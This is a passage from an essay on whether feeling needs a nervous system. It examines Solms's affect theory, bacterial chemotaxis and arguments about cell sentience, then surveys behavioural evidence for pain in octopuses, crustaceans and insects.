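Nagel's support matters because he made the hard problem famous before it had that name. In a 1974 essay he argued that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism, and that no existing physical theory could explain this. In a 2023 lecture that Solms and colleagues quote, he said Solms had made "a persuasive case" that affect is the core of experience. He thought basic states such as pain, hunger and thirst were the best place to look for a link between mind and body.

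But Nagel did not say that Solms had found the link. In the abstract of his lecture, Nagel proposes a property that is neither mental nor physical and that makes both the mental and physical aspects necessary. He thinks we would need new concepts to describe it, and he leaves open "whether the idea is intelligible". Solms agrees about where to look, but thinks the necessary concepts already exist in the mathematics of free energy and precision.

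Whether an affective zombie is impossible also depends on what "affective" means. The zombie is impossible by definition, like a married bachelor, if the word means "having feelings", but not if it means "regulating bodily needs as a person does".

Solms's comparison between feeling and legs is an answer to the objection that a different mechanism could do the same job without feeling, but the zombie has the same mechanism. Nobody can imagine a creature with working legs, muscles and nerves that walks across a room without moving, but it seems easy to imagine one that ranks its needs and feels nothing. That may only show how little we understand about feeling. Still, if Solms's mechanism explained feeling, we would expect to see from it why the zombie is impossible.

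He answers that body and mind are two appearances of one underlying process, as lightning and thunder are two appearances of an electrical discharge. He thinks it is a mistake to ask how one produces the other. But physicists can explain why the discharge produces both a flash and a bang. The current heats the air so much that it glows and expands violently. Nobody has explained why changes in precision should make suffocation feel like anything.

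Solms and colleagues try to close this gap with a new version of the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen colour. When she first sees red, she seems to learn something new. Solms and colleagues suggest that if Mary studied affect instead, she could conclude just from the mechanism they propose that there is something it is like to be a system with that mechanism.

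Mary could learn a lot this way. Even if she had never been short of breath, she could work out that air hunger is bad for a person, differs from overheating and drives the person to act. That is more than she could work out about the look of red. But to conclude that the person *feels* it, she would already need to know that any system with this mechanism has feelings, which is the point in dispute.

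## Does a single cell that regulates itself feel anything?

A bacterium has no nerves, but it regulates itself by taking in food, getting rid of waste, repairing its parts and swimming away from some poisons. If keeping a body alive were enough for feeling, bacteria would feel something. Damasio thinks they don't, while the psychologist Arthur Reber and the plant biologist František Baluška think they do. Bacterial chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, is useful to examine here because biologists understand it in unusual detail.

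### How a bacterium finds food

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims by rotating several thin filaments, each driven by its own motor. When all the motors turn one way, the filaments form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight "run" of about a second. When some motors reverse, the filaments separate and the cell "tumbles" for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a new, roughly random direction.

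To find food, the cell compares the concentration of a chemical now with its concentration a few seconds ago. In 1972 Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed this by rapidly mixing bacteria into a solution with a higher concentration of attractant. The new solution was the same everywhere, so no direction was better than any other, but the bacteria still swam smoothly for a while, hardly tumbling.

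The comparison works like this:

1. **Receptors bind the chemical.** *The cognitive cell* puts the number of receptors in one *E. coli* cell at upwards of 10,000.
2. **The receptors control an enzyme called CheA.** CheA attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which then drifts to the motors and makes a tumble more likely. When an attractant binds, CheA slows down, so the cell tumbles less.
3. **Other enzymes reset the receptors.** They add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, which gradually bring CheA back to its usual activity. If the concentration stops changing, the cell soon tumbles at its normal rate again, however much attractant there is.

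The methyl groups lag behind the binding of attractant, so they act as a record of the recent past. While the concentration rises, binding stays above the level they record, and runs last longer. Suppose a cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds when the concentration is rising and 1 second when it isn't. One run in each direction takes the cell 30 micrometres up and 20 back, a gain of 10 micrometres in 2.5 seconds. The cell gets closer to the food by delaying its turns while the concentration is rising, without steering towards it.

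Repellents have the opposite effect on the same enzyme. If a cell swims into more attractant and more repellent at once, the attractant might lower CheA's activity by 30 per cent while the repellent raises it by 20 per cent. The cell would then tumble a little less than usual and tend to keep going. With a stronger repellent, it would tend to turn back. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed bacteria to attractants and repellents together, and the more effective chemical determined which way the bacteria went.

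So a bacterium already has a common scale for weighing benefit against danger, which Veit thinks feeling evolved to provide. Either bacteria feel, or an organism can have such a scale without feeling. Veit could reply that an animal has to weigh many more things than a bacterium does, but that would explain only why the animal needs a bigger scale, not why it has to feel anything.

This description leaves a lot out. *The cognitive cell* warns that sorting everything a bacterium does into runs and tumbles is like sorting everything people do into walking and standing. But describing the movements in more detail would mean describing more chemistry, which would not in itself be evidence of feeling.

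### In what sense sugar is good for a bacterium

*Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* offers a simple definition of a good or bad stimulus:

V(s) = P(L | C, s) − P(L | no C)

Here V(s) is the valence of a stimulus s, L means the organism lives, and C means it comes into contact with the stimulus. If a cell has a 0.9 chance of surviving the day when it reaches a patch of sugar and a 0.6 chance when it doesn't, the sugar has a valence of +0.3. A poison that cuts the chance from 0.6 to 0.2 has a valence of −0.4. No term in the formula stands for feeling, and we could also use it to work out how bad frost is for a tomato plant.

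The formula also doesn't describe what the cell detects. *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, and more than a quarter of the attractants tested in bacteria and similar organisms act only as signals. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, give the example of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which swims towards GABA, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells in animals. For this bacterium, GABA is one sign of a plant root that it can infect. If a chemist used GABA to lure the cell to a place with no root, the cell would have made a mistake by the standard of its own survival.

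### Where the standard comes from

Philosophers use the term "biological normativity" for this standard, by which things can go well or badly for an organism whether or not it feels them. The French philosopher and physician Georges Canguilhem developed the idea in 1943, in a study of health and disease. He argued that doctors can't define health by averages alone, since an unusual pulse may suit the person who has it. He considered a state unhealthy when it leaves the organism able to cope with fewer conditions than before. The standard therefore comes from the organism, and Canguilhem thought even an amoeba, simply by living, prefers some things and excludes others.

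In the 1960s, Hans Jonas explained why organisms have such a standard and stones don't. A stone lasts without doing anything, but an organism has to keep replacing its matter in order to exist, and it can fail. Jonas concluded that every organism has a stake in its own survival, and he was willing to see a faint inner life in this.

The biologist Francisco Varela, at first with Humberto Maturana, described the same fact in more neutral terms. They called a system "autopoietic", or self-producing, if its processes make the parts that keep those processes going. A cell qualifies because its metabolism builds the membrane that holds the metabolism together. Varela pointed out that sugar is only a molecule until there is a cell whose way of life makes it food.

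*An enactive account of placebo effects* explains what Ezequiel Di Paolo found missing from the idea of self-production. The network either keeps producing itself or stops, so the idea can explain why death is bad for a cell but not why a hungry cell is worse off than a well-fed one. Di Paolo therefore added "adaptivity", an organism's ability to regulate itself and its relation to its surroundings so that it stays away from the limits of what it can survive. A bacterium that swims towards sugar *before* it starves is adaptive.

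The argument from self-regulation to feeling has three steps, and each needs its own premise.

The first step goes from self-maintenance to value. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, yet few people would say that wax is good for the flame. Di Paolo can exclude the flame because it doesn't regulate itself, and a thermostat because it doesn't produce itself. But he still has to assume that something that does both has an interest in lasting, not just a tendency to last. Someone who rejects that assumption can say that "good for the cell" is shorthand for a history in which cells that swam towards sugar left more descendants.

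The next step is from value to valence, which is a state of the organism itself. Something can be good for a cell without the cell registering it. A cell has valenced states only if something inside it varies with how well things are going for the cell and guides what it does. CheA roughly fits this description, although it responds to chemicals that usually matter for survival, not to survival itself.

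The last step is from valence to *felt* valence. *Consciousness at sea* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who describes a valenced experience as a kind of command, roughly "get more of this!", where "this" is the experience. The signal from CheA is a little like a command to keep going, but if it refers to anything, it refers to the sugar. To say that the bacterium feels good, we would have to add that it has an experience for the command to refer to, and nothing in Canguilhem, Varela or Di Paolo shows that it does.

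The psychologist Eliza Bliss-Moreau writes that most organisms other than plants probably have affect, perhaps in a rudimentary form, and mentions that bacteria move towards food and away from acid. A commentary, *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, objects that LeDoux, whom she cites, draws a different conclusion from the same behaviour. He traces survival circuits back to bacteria but does not attribute any feeling to bacteria.

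### Damasio's "covert" knowledge

Unlike Bliss-Moreau, Damasio and Damasio deny that bacteria feel, even though Damasio bases feeling on homeostasis and ties all value to need and all need to life. They accept that bacteria behave intelligently, but describe the knowledge behind this behaviour as "covert", meaning hidden from the creature that benefits from it. They argue that an organism can experience its situation only if it can represent it, which requires maps or images of its own body, and that it can't make these without a nervous system.

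They add that a bacterium's intelligence belongs to its species more than to the individual. *E. coli* is a good example. When it enters a mammal's gut, its surroundings first get warmer and then run short of oxygen. In the laboratory, warmth alone makes it adjust its gene activity for life without oxygen, even when oxygen is plentiful. This is a simple form of allostasis, but the cell didn't learn it. According to Robinson and colleagues, natural selection favoured mutations that happened to link the two responses.

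Chemotaxis fits less well. *E. coli* inherits the machinery, but the methyl groups on a cell's receptors reflect where that cell has just been. This information is specific to the individual cell, even if it lasts only a few seconds.

It is also unclear why a map should make the difference between regulation and feeling. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* quotes Damasio's best answer, which is that neurons are "about" the body and together form a "virtual surrogate" of it. In an animal, then, one set of cells represents the condition of all the others, whereas a bacterium has no other cells to do this. This difference helps to explain how a large body can act as a unit. But a hospital monitor also represents a patient's pulse, temperature and oxygen, and nobody thinks it feels anything.

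Damasio would say that the monitor is outside the body and that feeling needs comingling as well as a map. A bacterium has plenty of comingling, since its signalling molecules float in the same fluid as the rest of its chemistry, but on his view it lacks the map.

But cells do have some kinds of self-representation. Some of *E. coli*'s receptors respond to changes in the cell's own energy supply, so the cell can move towards places where its metabolism runs well. *I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* models chemotaxis as a process in which sensing the environment and sensing the cell's internal state constrain each other. *E. coli* even has something like a map of its own shape. The Min system, a group of proteins, sweeps back and forth between the two ends of the cell. This keeps the average concentration of a division inhibitor lowest in the middle, where the cell builds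 the wall that divides it in two.

Damasio and Damasio write at one point that organisms without nervous systems have only a "limited possibility" of representing their situation, which is easier to defend than the claim that they have none. They could say that feeling requires a much richer map, one that combines many bodily variables and that the organism can use in new ways. This would be a sensible requirement, but it would concern how an organism handles information, and they would need a further argument to show that only neurons can meet it.

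### The case for sentient cells

In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) argue against Damasio that, although many researchers treat a nervous system as necessary for consciousness, none has identified anything neurons do to create it that other cells can't do. Their theory, the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC), holds that life and sentience began together at least 3.4 billion years ago, and that all living things, and only living things, are conscious and have experiences that are good or bad for them.

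Their question about neurons is a good one, and Damasio and Solms don't fully answer it. Nobody can yet explain why nervous systems feel, but that isn't evidence that bacteria do.

Reber and colleagues rely mostly on behaviour as positive evidence that cells are sentient. They say that bacteria learn, remember, navigate, make decisions and cooperate, and that some risk themselves to support other cells in distress. They find it "inconceivable" that unthinking mechanisms could produce all this, partly because each ability would have had to evolve separately. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such abilities "competence without comprehension", and Reber and colleagues reply that he never said how the competence arose.

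Chemotaxis is a counterexample. The same few proteins let *E. coli* remember briefly, navigate and settle conflicts, so these three abilities didn't have to evolve one by one. Robinson and colleagues point out that a fairly simple set of equations describes the whole process. They also find no convincing evidence that bacteria can learn associations, the most impressive item on the list. They attribute differences in behavior between genetically identical cells to chance differences in how much of each protein a cell contains.

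But they go too far in saying that this leaves "no place for consciousness", and that a bacterium makes no choice because its current state determines what it does. A complete account of the chemistry of a human brain might not mention feelings either, and a brain's current state may determine what a person does next. *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* (Nesin and Chandrankunnel, 2025) makes a similar reply, noting that chance differences between molecules also affect how neurons behave.

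A better version of the argument starts with two hypothetical *E. coli* cells that have exactly the same proteins in the same places, only one of which feels. The equations predict the same runs and tumbles for both, so feeling would explain nothing about what we observe. We could say the same of two people, but each of us knows from our own case that there is an experience to explain. We can argue that other people and many animals have experiences because they are similar to us. That argument is very weak for a bacterium, and no unexplained behaviour gives us another reason to think it feels.

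Nesin and Chandrankunnel argue that bacterial signalling pathways join and branch as pathways in the brain do, which makes the cell's behaviour flexible and may indicate conscious decisions. In the cholera bacterium, for example, two different chemical signals must arrive together before the cells switch to living as a colony. Robinson and colleagues reported the year before that most bacterial sensory pathways work independently, so the two sides partly disagree about the biology. But flexible behaviour wouldn't show that a cell is conscious. Nesin and Chandrankunnel mainly compare the cell's behaviour to skilled movement in people, much of which happens without our noticing. *Debunking a myth* argues that cells can adjust in complex ways without any consciousness, and that it is a false choice to say they must be either hard-wired or conscious.

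### Is it only an argument about words?

Reber and colleagues suspect that they and Damasio disagree mainly about labels. They treat "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, and see this as an advantage because it avoids endless requests for definitions. Robinson and colleagues object that this obscures the question of whether cells feel anything. Hardly anyone would deny that bacteria are sentient if the word means able to sense, remember and respond, but evidence of sensing and memory isn't enough to show that they can *feel*. Robinson and colleagues also complain that the theory once attributed only the most basic consciousness to cells and now attributes self-awareness to them too.

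The argument about anaesthetics has the same weakness, because an anaesthetic can stop a cell from responding whether or not the cell felt anything. Reber and colleagues ask why drugs that block pain would affect plants if plants feel no pain. Robinson and colleagues answer that anaesthetics act on ion channels and other parts that plant and animal cells share, so they should affect both.

Robinson and colleagues also object that if every nerve cell were conscious, the brain could have no unconscious processes, such as reflexes. This objection is less convincing, because a person might be unaware of a reflex even if each of the cells involved had some tiny experience of its own. The main difficulty for Reber and colleagues is explaining how billions of tiny experiences combine into one person's thirst, and why the cells that control blood pressure contribute nothing to it. If they can't explain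 this, cell sentience doesn't help to explain human feeling, even if it exists.

Reber and colleagues have one more argument, which they call the "emergentist's dilemma". If birds were the first animals to feel, how did they get this ability from ancestors that were "dumb as rocks"? It is hard to imagine a chick that could feel hatching from a parent that could not. But feeling might have appeared by degrees, with no definite first case. Reber and colleagues also say that flight and other great innovations had precursors in ancient microbes. That is true in a sense, but no microbe could fly. A bacterium's way of telling good from bad could likewise be a precursor of feeling without being a feeling.

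They admit that they too have a dilemma, because they must explain how lifeless chemicals became a cell that feels. They expect the answer to involve the membrane, its receptors, the cell's internal skeleton and the exchange of molecules with the outside. Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021), in *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, emphasise that the membrane is electrically excitable and separates the inside of the cell from the outside. These structures could explain how a cell responds as a unit, but that leaves open why any of it should feel like something. Damasio faces the same question about bare nerve fibres, though here it concerns the origin of life.

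### Value without a verdict on feeling

*Valuing what happens* (2021), by Pamela Lyon and Franz Kuchling, avoids most of these difficulties by claiming less. Its approach, which Lyon calls "biogenic", starts from what any organism must do to stay alive and works up from there, rather than down from human emotion. Every organism has to tell advantage from harm, so Lyon and Kuchling think researchers can study valence in any organism, including bacteria, and eventually model it on a computer. They attribute valence to every cell but don't claim that cells feel, and the subtitle describes an approach to valence "and (potentially) affect".

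This position is useful because researchers can measure what attracts a bacterium and whether it helps the bacterium survive. It also avoids a problem that Robinson and colleagues raise for Reber, which is that we know directly what sentience is only from human experience. We can define advantage and harm without referring to that experience, but we probably can't define feeling that way. However, readers may take "valence" to mean something felt. Robinson and colleagues explain the word "valenced" as "emotionally felt" when Reber uses it.

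The philosopher Evan Thompson, who worked with Varela, goes a little further. He thinks that every living thing "makes sense" of its surroundings, because it responds to them in terms of its own needs. In *Mind in Life* (2007), he doubted that this involves experience in the simplest organisms and suggested that experience needs a nervous system. By 2022, in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, he found a plausible case for feeling in all living things, but still saw a gap between responding to what is good or bad for the organism and feeling it. He leaves open whether single cells feel, which Reber asserts and Damasio denies. This seems reasonable given how little evidence there is about that gap, though I think Damasio is much more likely to be right.

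Solms is closer to Damasio. He writes that all living creatures are homeostatic, but he does not claim that they are all conscious, any more than thermostats are. He distinguishes subjectivity from consciousness, so he can accept that things are good or bad from a bacterium's point of view without saying that it feels them. On his theory, a bacterium doesn't need feeling because it can get by on built-in responses.

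But Solms's own example makes this line hard to draw. The person in his burning building has never been there before and gets out by moving wherever air hunger eases. *E. coli* uses much the same method in a drop of water that is new to it, and can even find oxygen this way. Solms could point out that the person can also remember a corridor, learn from a wrong turn and weigh the smoke against the heat. Those are real differences, but they concern what the person can do with the signal. The basic method of following an improving signal out of danger works in a cell that, according to Solms, feels nothing.

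## Which behaviours would show that a simple animal feels?

A bacterium can swim away from poison, and it probably feels nothing, so a crab or a bee escaping harm isn't enough to show that it feels. Researchers look instead for behavioural markers, which are behaviours that give evidence of feeling but not proof. Most of these markers concern pain. Nociception, in which an animal's nerves detect harm and trigger a response, can happen without any pain. For example, a severed octopus arm pulls back from a pinch but not from a gentle touch.

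Paul and colleagues treat an emotion as a loose combination of a feeling, changes in attention and judgement, a readiness to act, an outward expression and a bodily reaction. Researchers can measure the last four without first deciding whether the animal feels anything, but it is difficult to work out how much those measurements reveal about the feeling.

### What a marker has to predict

If pain feels bad to an animal, the feeling should affect its behaviour beyond the first flinch. Unlike a fixed reflex, it should outlast the stimulus, compete with other things the animal wants and help the animal learn new ways to avoid harm.

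Hermit crabs show one such lasting effect. In *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*, Elwood (2025) describes how he and his colleagues gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells, then offered them an empty shell. Even 24 hours later, shocked crabs inspected the new shell less carefully than unshocked crabs did, and seemed to value their old shells less. This is more than a reflex, but a stored record that the old shell was bad would explain it whether or not the crabs felt anything.

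A good marker is therefore a behaviour that unfelt processes rarely produce, and only people can tell us which processes are unfelt. In people, some kinds of learning seem to depend on awareness. One is trace conditioning, in which a signal ends some time before the event it predicts. Fruit flies can also learn this way, according to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, so either flies have some awareness or trace conditioning needs awareness only in brains like ours.

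Because no single marker is decisive, researchers combine them. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that crabs feel pain, and that a feeling animal is three times as likely as an unfeeling one to pass a test. If crabs pass, the chance rises to 25 per cent. If they pass three such tests, and the results are independent, it rises to 75 per cent. But if any animal that passes one of the tests would also pass the other two, the chance stays at 25 per cent. For this reason, Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, give more weight to findings that rule out different explanations than to several measures of one response.

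A sceptic would mainly dispute the assumption that the behaviour is three times as likely if the animal feels as if it doesn't. Someone who thinks unfelt processing would produce the same behaviour just as often would set that ratio at one, and then no number of these tests would change their mind.

### Eight criteria for sentience

The best-known attempt to combine markers helped persuade the British government to include octopuses, crabs and their relatives in a law on animal sentience. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew on more than 300 studies. Cephalopods include octopuses, cuttlefish and squid, while decapods include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. The review asks whether an animal:

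1. has nociceptors, which are sensors for harmful stimuli
2. has brain regions that combine information from different sources
3. has nerve pathways that connect the nociceptors to those regions
4. responds differently to harm when painkillers, anaesthetics or similar chemicals act on its nervous system
5. weighs a threat against a chance of reward
6. protects an injured part flexibly, for example by guarding or grooming it
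7. learns about harm in ways that go beyond getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it
8. shows that it values painkillers or anaesthetics when injured

Birch and colleagues then graded their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. These are some of the 2021 grades:

| Criterion | Octopuses | Cuttlefish | Squid | True crabs | Clawed lobsters and crayfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
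| 1. Nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High | High |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high | Very high |
| 3. Connections between them | High | High | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Effects of drugs | High | Low | Low | Very high | Very high |
| 5. Trade-offs | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| 6. Flexible self-protection | Very high | Medium | Low | Very high | Low |
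| 7. Learning about harm | Very high | Very high | High | High | Medium |
| 8. Valuing painkillers | High | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

Seven criteria met with high or very high confidence count as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five as "strong" and three as "substantial". An animal could therefore reach "substantial" on anatomy alone. Low confidence on a criterion means that the evidence is thin or poor, not that the animal probably fails it, and Birch and colleagues were never confident that any group failed a criterion. The totals therefore depend partly on how much scientists have studied each animal, and they have studied octopuses and true crabs most.

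In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues have since tightened the wording of the criteria and added newer studies. They no longer count the simplest kind of conditioning, in which a signal and a harmful event overlap in time, and they require a trade-off to involve a common measure of value in the brain. In the final version (2026), octopuses meet six criteria instead of seven, cuttlefish six instead of four, and squid five instead of four. Nautiluses, which few people have studied, meet one.

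The cuttlefish's ratings rose on two criteria largely because of a single experiment. In *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish*, researchers tested 41 animals and injected acetic acid into one arm of some of them. The injected cuttlefish brushed the spot with their other arms, and lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, reduced the brushing. This result counts towards both flexible self-protection and response to a drug. But both can be explained without feeling if the acid makes nerves fire, the firing triggers grooming, and lidocaine silences the nerves. Counting the two criteria as independent evidence therefore makes the case for feeling look stronger than it is.

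Birch extended his survey to other animals in a 2024 book. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), he treats insects as candidates for sentience and snails and their relatives as a priority for research. He found too little evidence to judge spiders. He seems fairly confident that nematode worms merely respond to stimuli, and he finds no credible evidence of sentience in plants or single cells.

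### Places where something good happened

In 2024 a conference in Kathmandu brought together many leading researchers on animal and artificial consciousness. The 27 people invited included Birch, Merker, Solms and Veit. In an informal poll, the experts chose hedonic place preference as the single test they thought gave the most compelling evidence that a non-human agent is conscious.

In an ordinary place preference test, an animal gets food in one part of its tank and then spends more time there. Solms and colleagues think instinct can explain this, because natural selection has prepared animals to go where food is. In the hedonic version, the animal instead gets a drug with no nutritional value, such as cocaine or morphine. Zebrafish still return to where they received such drugs. Their ancestors never encountered cocaine, so the natural explanation is that the fish like how it feels.

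However, natural selection did give fish a system for learning from reward, and a drug could act on that system directly. It might strengthen whatever the fish had just done, including swimming to one end of the tank, without producing any pleasure. Solms and colleagues reply that human addiction also hijacks a reward signal, which is true but doesn't show that every hijacked signal is felt. They accept that passing the test isn't enough to show feeling and think the mechanism behind the behaviour matters more, including in the artificial agent they hope to test in the same way. The poll shows which test impressed a group of experts, some of whom already had theories about feeling, but it doesn't show that the test works.

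Researchers also use place tests to study pain. *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* describes rodents that avoid a chamber where they received an injection of acetic acid. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook tried this with pygmy octopuses, in groups of seven or eight. Each octopus first explored a tank with a spotted chamber and a striped one. Crook injected some of them with acid and confined them in the chamber they had preferred. These octopuses later avoided that chamber, while those given salt water kept their original preference.

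Another group received acid before going into the chamber they initially preferred, then lidocaine before spending 20 minutes in the other one. These octopuses came to prefer the second chamber. Lidocaine did not change the preferences of octopuses that had received salt water instead of acid.

Schnell and colleagues noticed that Crook's experiment lacked a control group. The octopuses could have switched chambers because they received acid in the first or because they got relief in the second. Crook needed a group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine. If those animals had switched just as much, avoiding the first chamber would have been enough to explain the result. So the experiment is convincing evidence that octopuses learn to avoid a place where they were hurt, but less convincing evidence that they value a painkiller when injured. This is why octopuses now meet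 six criteria instead of seven.

*Designing Brains for Pain* gives a different reason to doubt that octopuses' responses to harm show pain. An octopus with one system of brain lobes removed still swims away from harm and can still learn by sight to avoid electric shocks. That visual learning depends on other lobes. If pain explained all these responses, the paper argues, it would have to arise separately in several parts of the brain, which seems unlikely. But each lobe might use pain for one purpose without generating it. Roger still felt pain after losing nearly all of his insula, and nobody concludes that his pain must arise separately in every region that responds to harm.

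In fruit flies, researchers can follow the process nerve by nerve. In *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025) genetically altered flies so that red light switched on particular sensory nerves. The flies walked around an arena in which some of the four quadrants lit up. Switching on most kinds of touch and movement sensors made the flies briefly pause or groom. But when the light switched on heat-sensitive nerves in the abdomen, the flies ran and jumped, then kept avoiding the lit quadrants for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. The avoidance grew stronger with repeated trials.

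Jones and colleagues then activated three sets of nerve cells that carry these signals up to the brain. All three made flies walk faster. One set also made them jump, and a different set was the only one to produce lasting avoidance. This last set connects with dopamine cells that help form memories of bad events. Escape and avoidance therefore use different pathways, so avoidance is more than a prolonged escape reflex. The wiring also shows how a fly could learn to stay away from a place through ordinary signalling. That makes it harder to argue that only a feeling could explain the behaviour, though it doesn't prove that flies feel nothing, since human pain has its wiring too.

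### Trading harm against reward

People will put up with more pain for a bigger reward. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested whether bees do the same. They let 41 bees forage, one at a time, from four feeders marked with colours. Two feeders always held a 40 per cent sugar solution. The other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the group. After several foraging trips, the researchers heated the two feeders that always held 40 per cent to 55 °C.

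When all four feeders were equally sweet, bees made half their feeding visits to the two that could be heated if these were cool. That share fell to 30 per cent when they were hot. Bees visited the hot feeders more often when the cool ones held weaker sugar solution. This trade-off was only just statistically significant (P = 0.039), so repeating the experiment with more bees would be useful.

The bees also learned to use the feeders' colours or positions as cues. They landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip, but only 1.09 times on their last. They were therefore weighing their memory of the sugar against their memory of the heat, which they must do in the brain rather than in the nerves of their feet.

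Hermit crabs show the difference between a reflex and a decision even more clearly. Elwood and Mirjam Appel slowly raised the voltage of the shocks inside the crabs' shells. The crabs first flinched at about the same voltage whatever kind of shell they were in. But they abandoned shells from a species they disliked at a lower voltage than shells from one they liked. In a later experiment, fewer crabs left their shells if the water smelled of a predator.

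Elwood also reports a 2024 experiment on shore crabs, which hide from bright light. The crabs received shocks of 0, 6 or 12 volts in a dark shelter. After 15 trials, they were more likely to enter the shelter when the light outside was bright and the shocks had been weak. The 2021 review reported low confidence that true crabs trade off avoiding one harm against avoiding another, and this experiment adds some of the missing evidence.

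An organism can still make trade-offs without feeling anything. *E. coli* weighs attractants against repellents, and it has no brain. Schnell and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring central, flexible processing, which bees and shore crabs seem to have. Such processing makes the decision more like ours, but it doesn't explain why a central decision would have to be felt.

Some apparent trade-offs aren't decisions. In one study, hungry cuttlefish needed a stronger low-frequency vibration before they fled, which could mean that they were risking more for food. But hunger might have dulled their ability to detect the threat, as it does in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 nerve cells. The hungry cuttlefish were slower to flee from vibrations of 3 cycles per second but not 9, and neither explanation obviously predicts this difference. Schnell and colleagues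 recommend keeping hunger and threat constant while changing the quality of the food, which is close to the design of the bumblebee experiment.

Nematodes also choose between conflicting signals, which can be enough to pass a loose version of the trade-off test. But Gibbons and colleagues note that the worms rely on what they are sensing at the time, so they can still fail a stricter version. This fits Birch's view that nematodes are unlikely to be sentient.

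### Tending a wound

In *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets*, Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues tested whether crickets care for a burned antenna. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they used 80 crickets, half of them male, and touched one antenna for five seconds with a soldering iron at 65 °C, which was hot enough to be painful but not to cause lasting damage. Each cricket also had a trial with a harmless touch and one with no touch, in random order. The crickets were more likely to groom the heated antenna, and did so for longer. White and Lynch compare this with a dog licking a sore paw, according to Newser.

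A smaller project with another species, *Assessing Antennal Grooming as a Flexible Self-Protective Behaviour in Two-Spotted Crickets* (Taylor, 2025), had more mixed results. When Taylor used a 70 °C probe, both sexes groomed the heated antenna in longer bouts, but only females groomed it in more bouts. The crickets also favoured the right antenna. These details don't undermine the main result, but they suggest that duration is a more reliable measure than frequency.

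Well-aimed grooming is not by itself much evidence of pain. The criterion assumes that an animal that tends the right spot has represented the injury's location in its brain, but a fly's nerve cord can direct grooming to the right place without the brain. In the 2025 fruit fly study, Jones and colleagues aimed a laser at the heat-sensitive nerves on the abdomen. Intact flies ran and jumped, while headless flies kicked and groomed their abdomens. The pathway is different for a cricket's antenna, which connects to the brain.

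Octopuses direct their responses at the wound, and they also vary them over time and between injuries. In a 2014 experiment, octopuses with a crushed arm held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes. Six hours later they had stopped grooming, but three of the five injured animals wrapped neighbouring arms around the injury. In Crook's experiment, octopuses that received acid stripped away some of the skin at the site, which octopuses with crushed, pinched or cut skin don't do. This variation is harder to explain as one fixed reflex, though several unfelt routines could still produce it.

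After an injury to an arm, squid flee sooner from threats and react more strongly to touch, but they never tend the wound, even though they can reach nearby parts of the body. Recordings show that their nerves become more sensitive on both sides of the body, not only near the injury. A squid may therefore become generally wary without registering where it is hurt, which would help explain why it doesn't tend the wound. This evidence fits equally well with a squid that feels bad all over and one that has oversensitive nerves but feels nothing. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* reports heightened sensitivity in *Lasius niger*, which can be interpreted in the same two ways.

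The clearest dispute over a replication concerns prawns. In 2008 Elwood's group brushed one antenna of each of 144 glass prawns with acetic acid, sodium hydroxide or water, or pinched it. The prawns groomed and rubbed the antenna after the acid or sodium hydroxide, and did so less if it had first been treated with benzocaine, a local anaesthetic. They also rubbed a pinched antenna, but benzocaine didn't reduce that. Two years later, Puri and Faulkes tried similar chemicals on two kinds of shrimp and a crayfish and saw no increase in grooming or rubbing.

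Elwood argues that Puri and Faulkes didn't really replicate his study. They had only 17 to 24 animals in each analysis, used hydrochloric acid instead of acetic acid, ran statistical tests that didn't suit their design, and didn't test whether an anaesthetic reduced the response. He has an obvious interest in defending his own result, but these objections are sensible, and studies of other crabs have since found similar wound-directed behaviour. Still, none of the three species Puri and Faulkes tested was the glass prawn, so the safest conclusion is that some decapods tend an injured part and others may not.

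### Taking painkillers when injured

An animal that seeks out a painkiller only when hurt would give better evidence of feeling than one that merely calms down after being injected with one. The choice of drug also matters. Lidocaine stops signals in the nerves near an injury, so an animal that seeks it may want only to end those signals. Morphine also acts in the brain, where a feeling would presumably arise.

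In 2017 Julia Groening and her colleagues offered injured honeybees sugar solution with or without morphine. Some bees had a clip squeezing one leg, and others had lost the end of a leg. Neither group shifted its preference towards the morphine. The bees with amputations drank more of both solutions, perhaps because healing takes energy. The result is clearly negative, but it could mean only that morphine doesn't relieve pain in bees, or that they can't connect its taste with a later effect.

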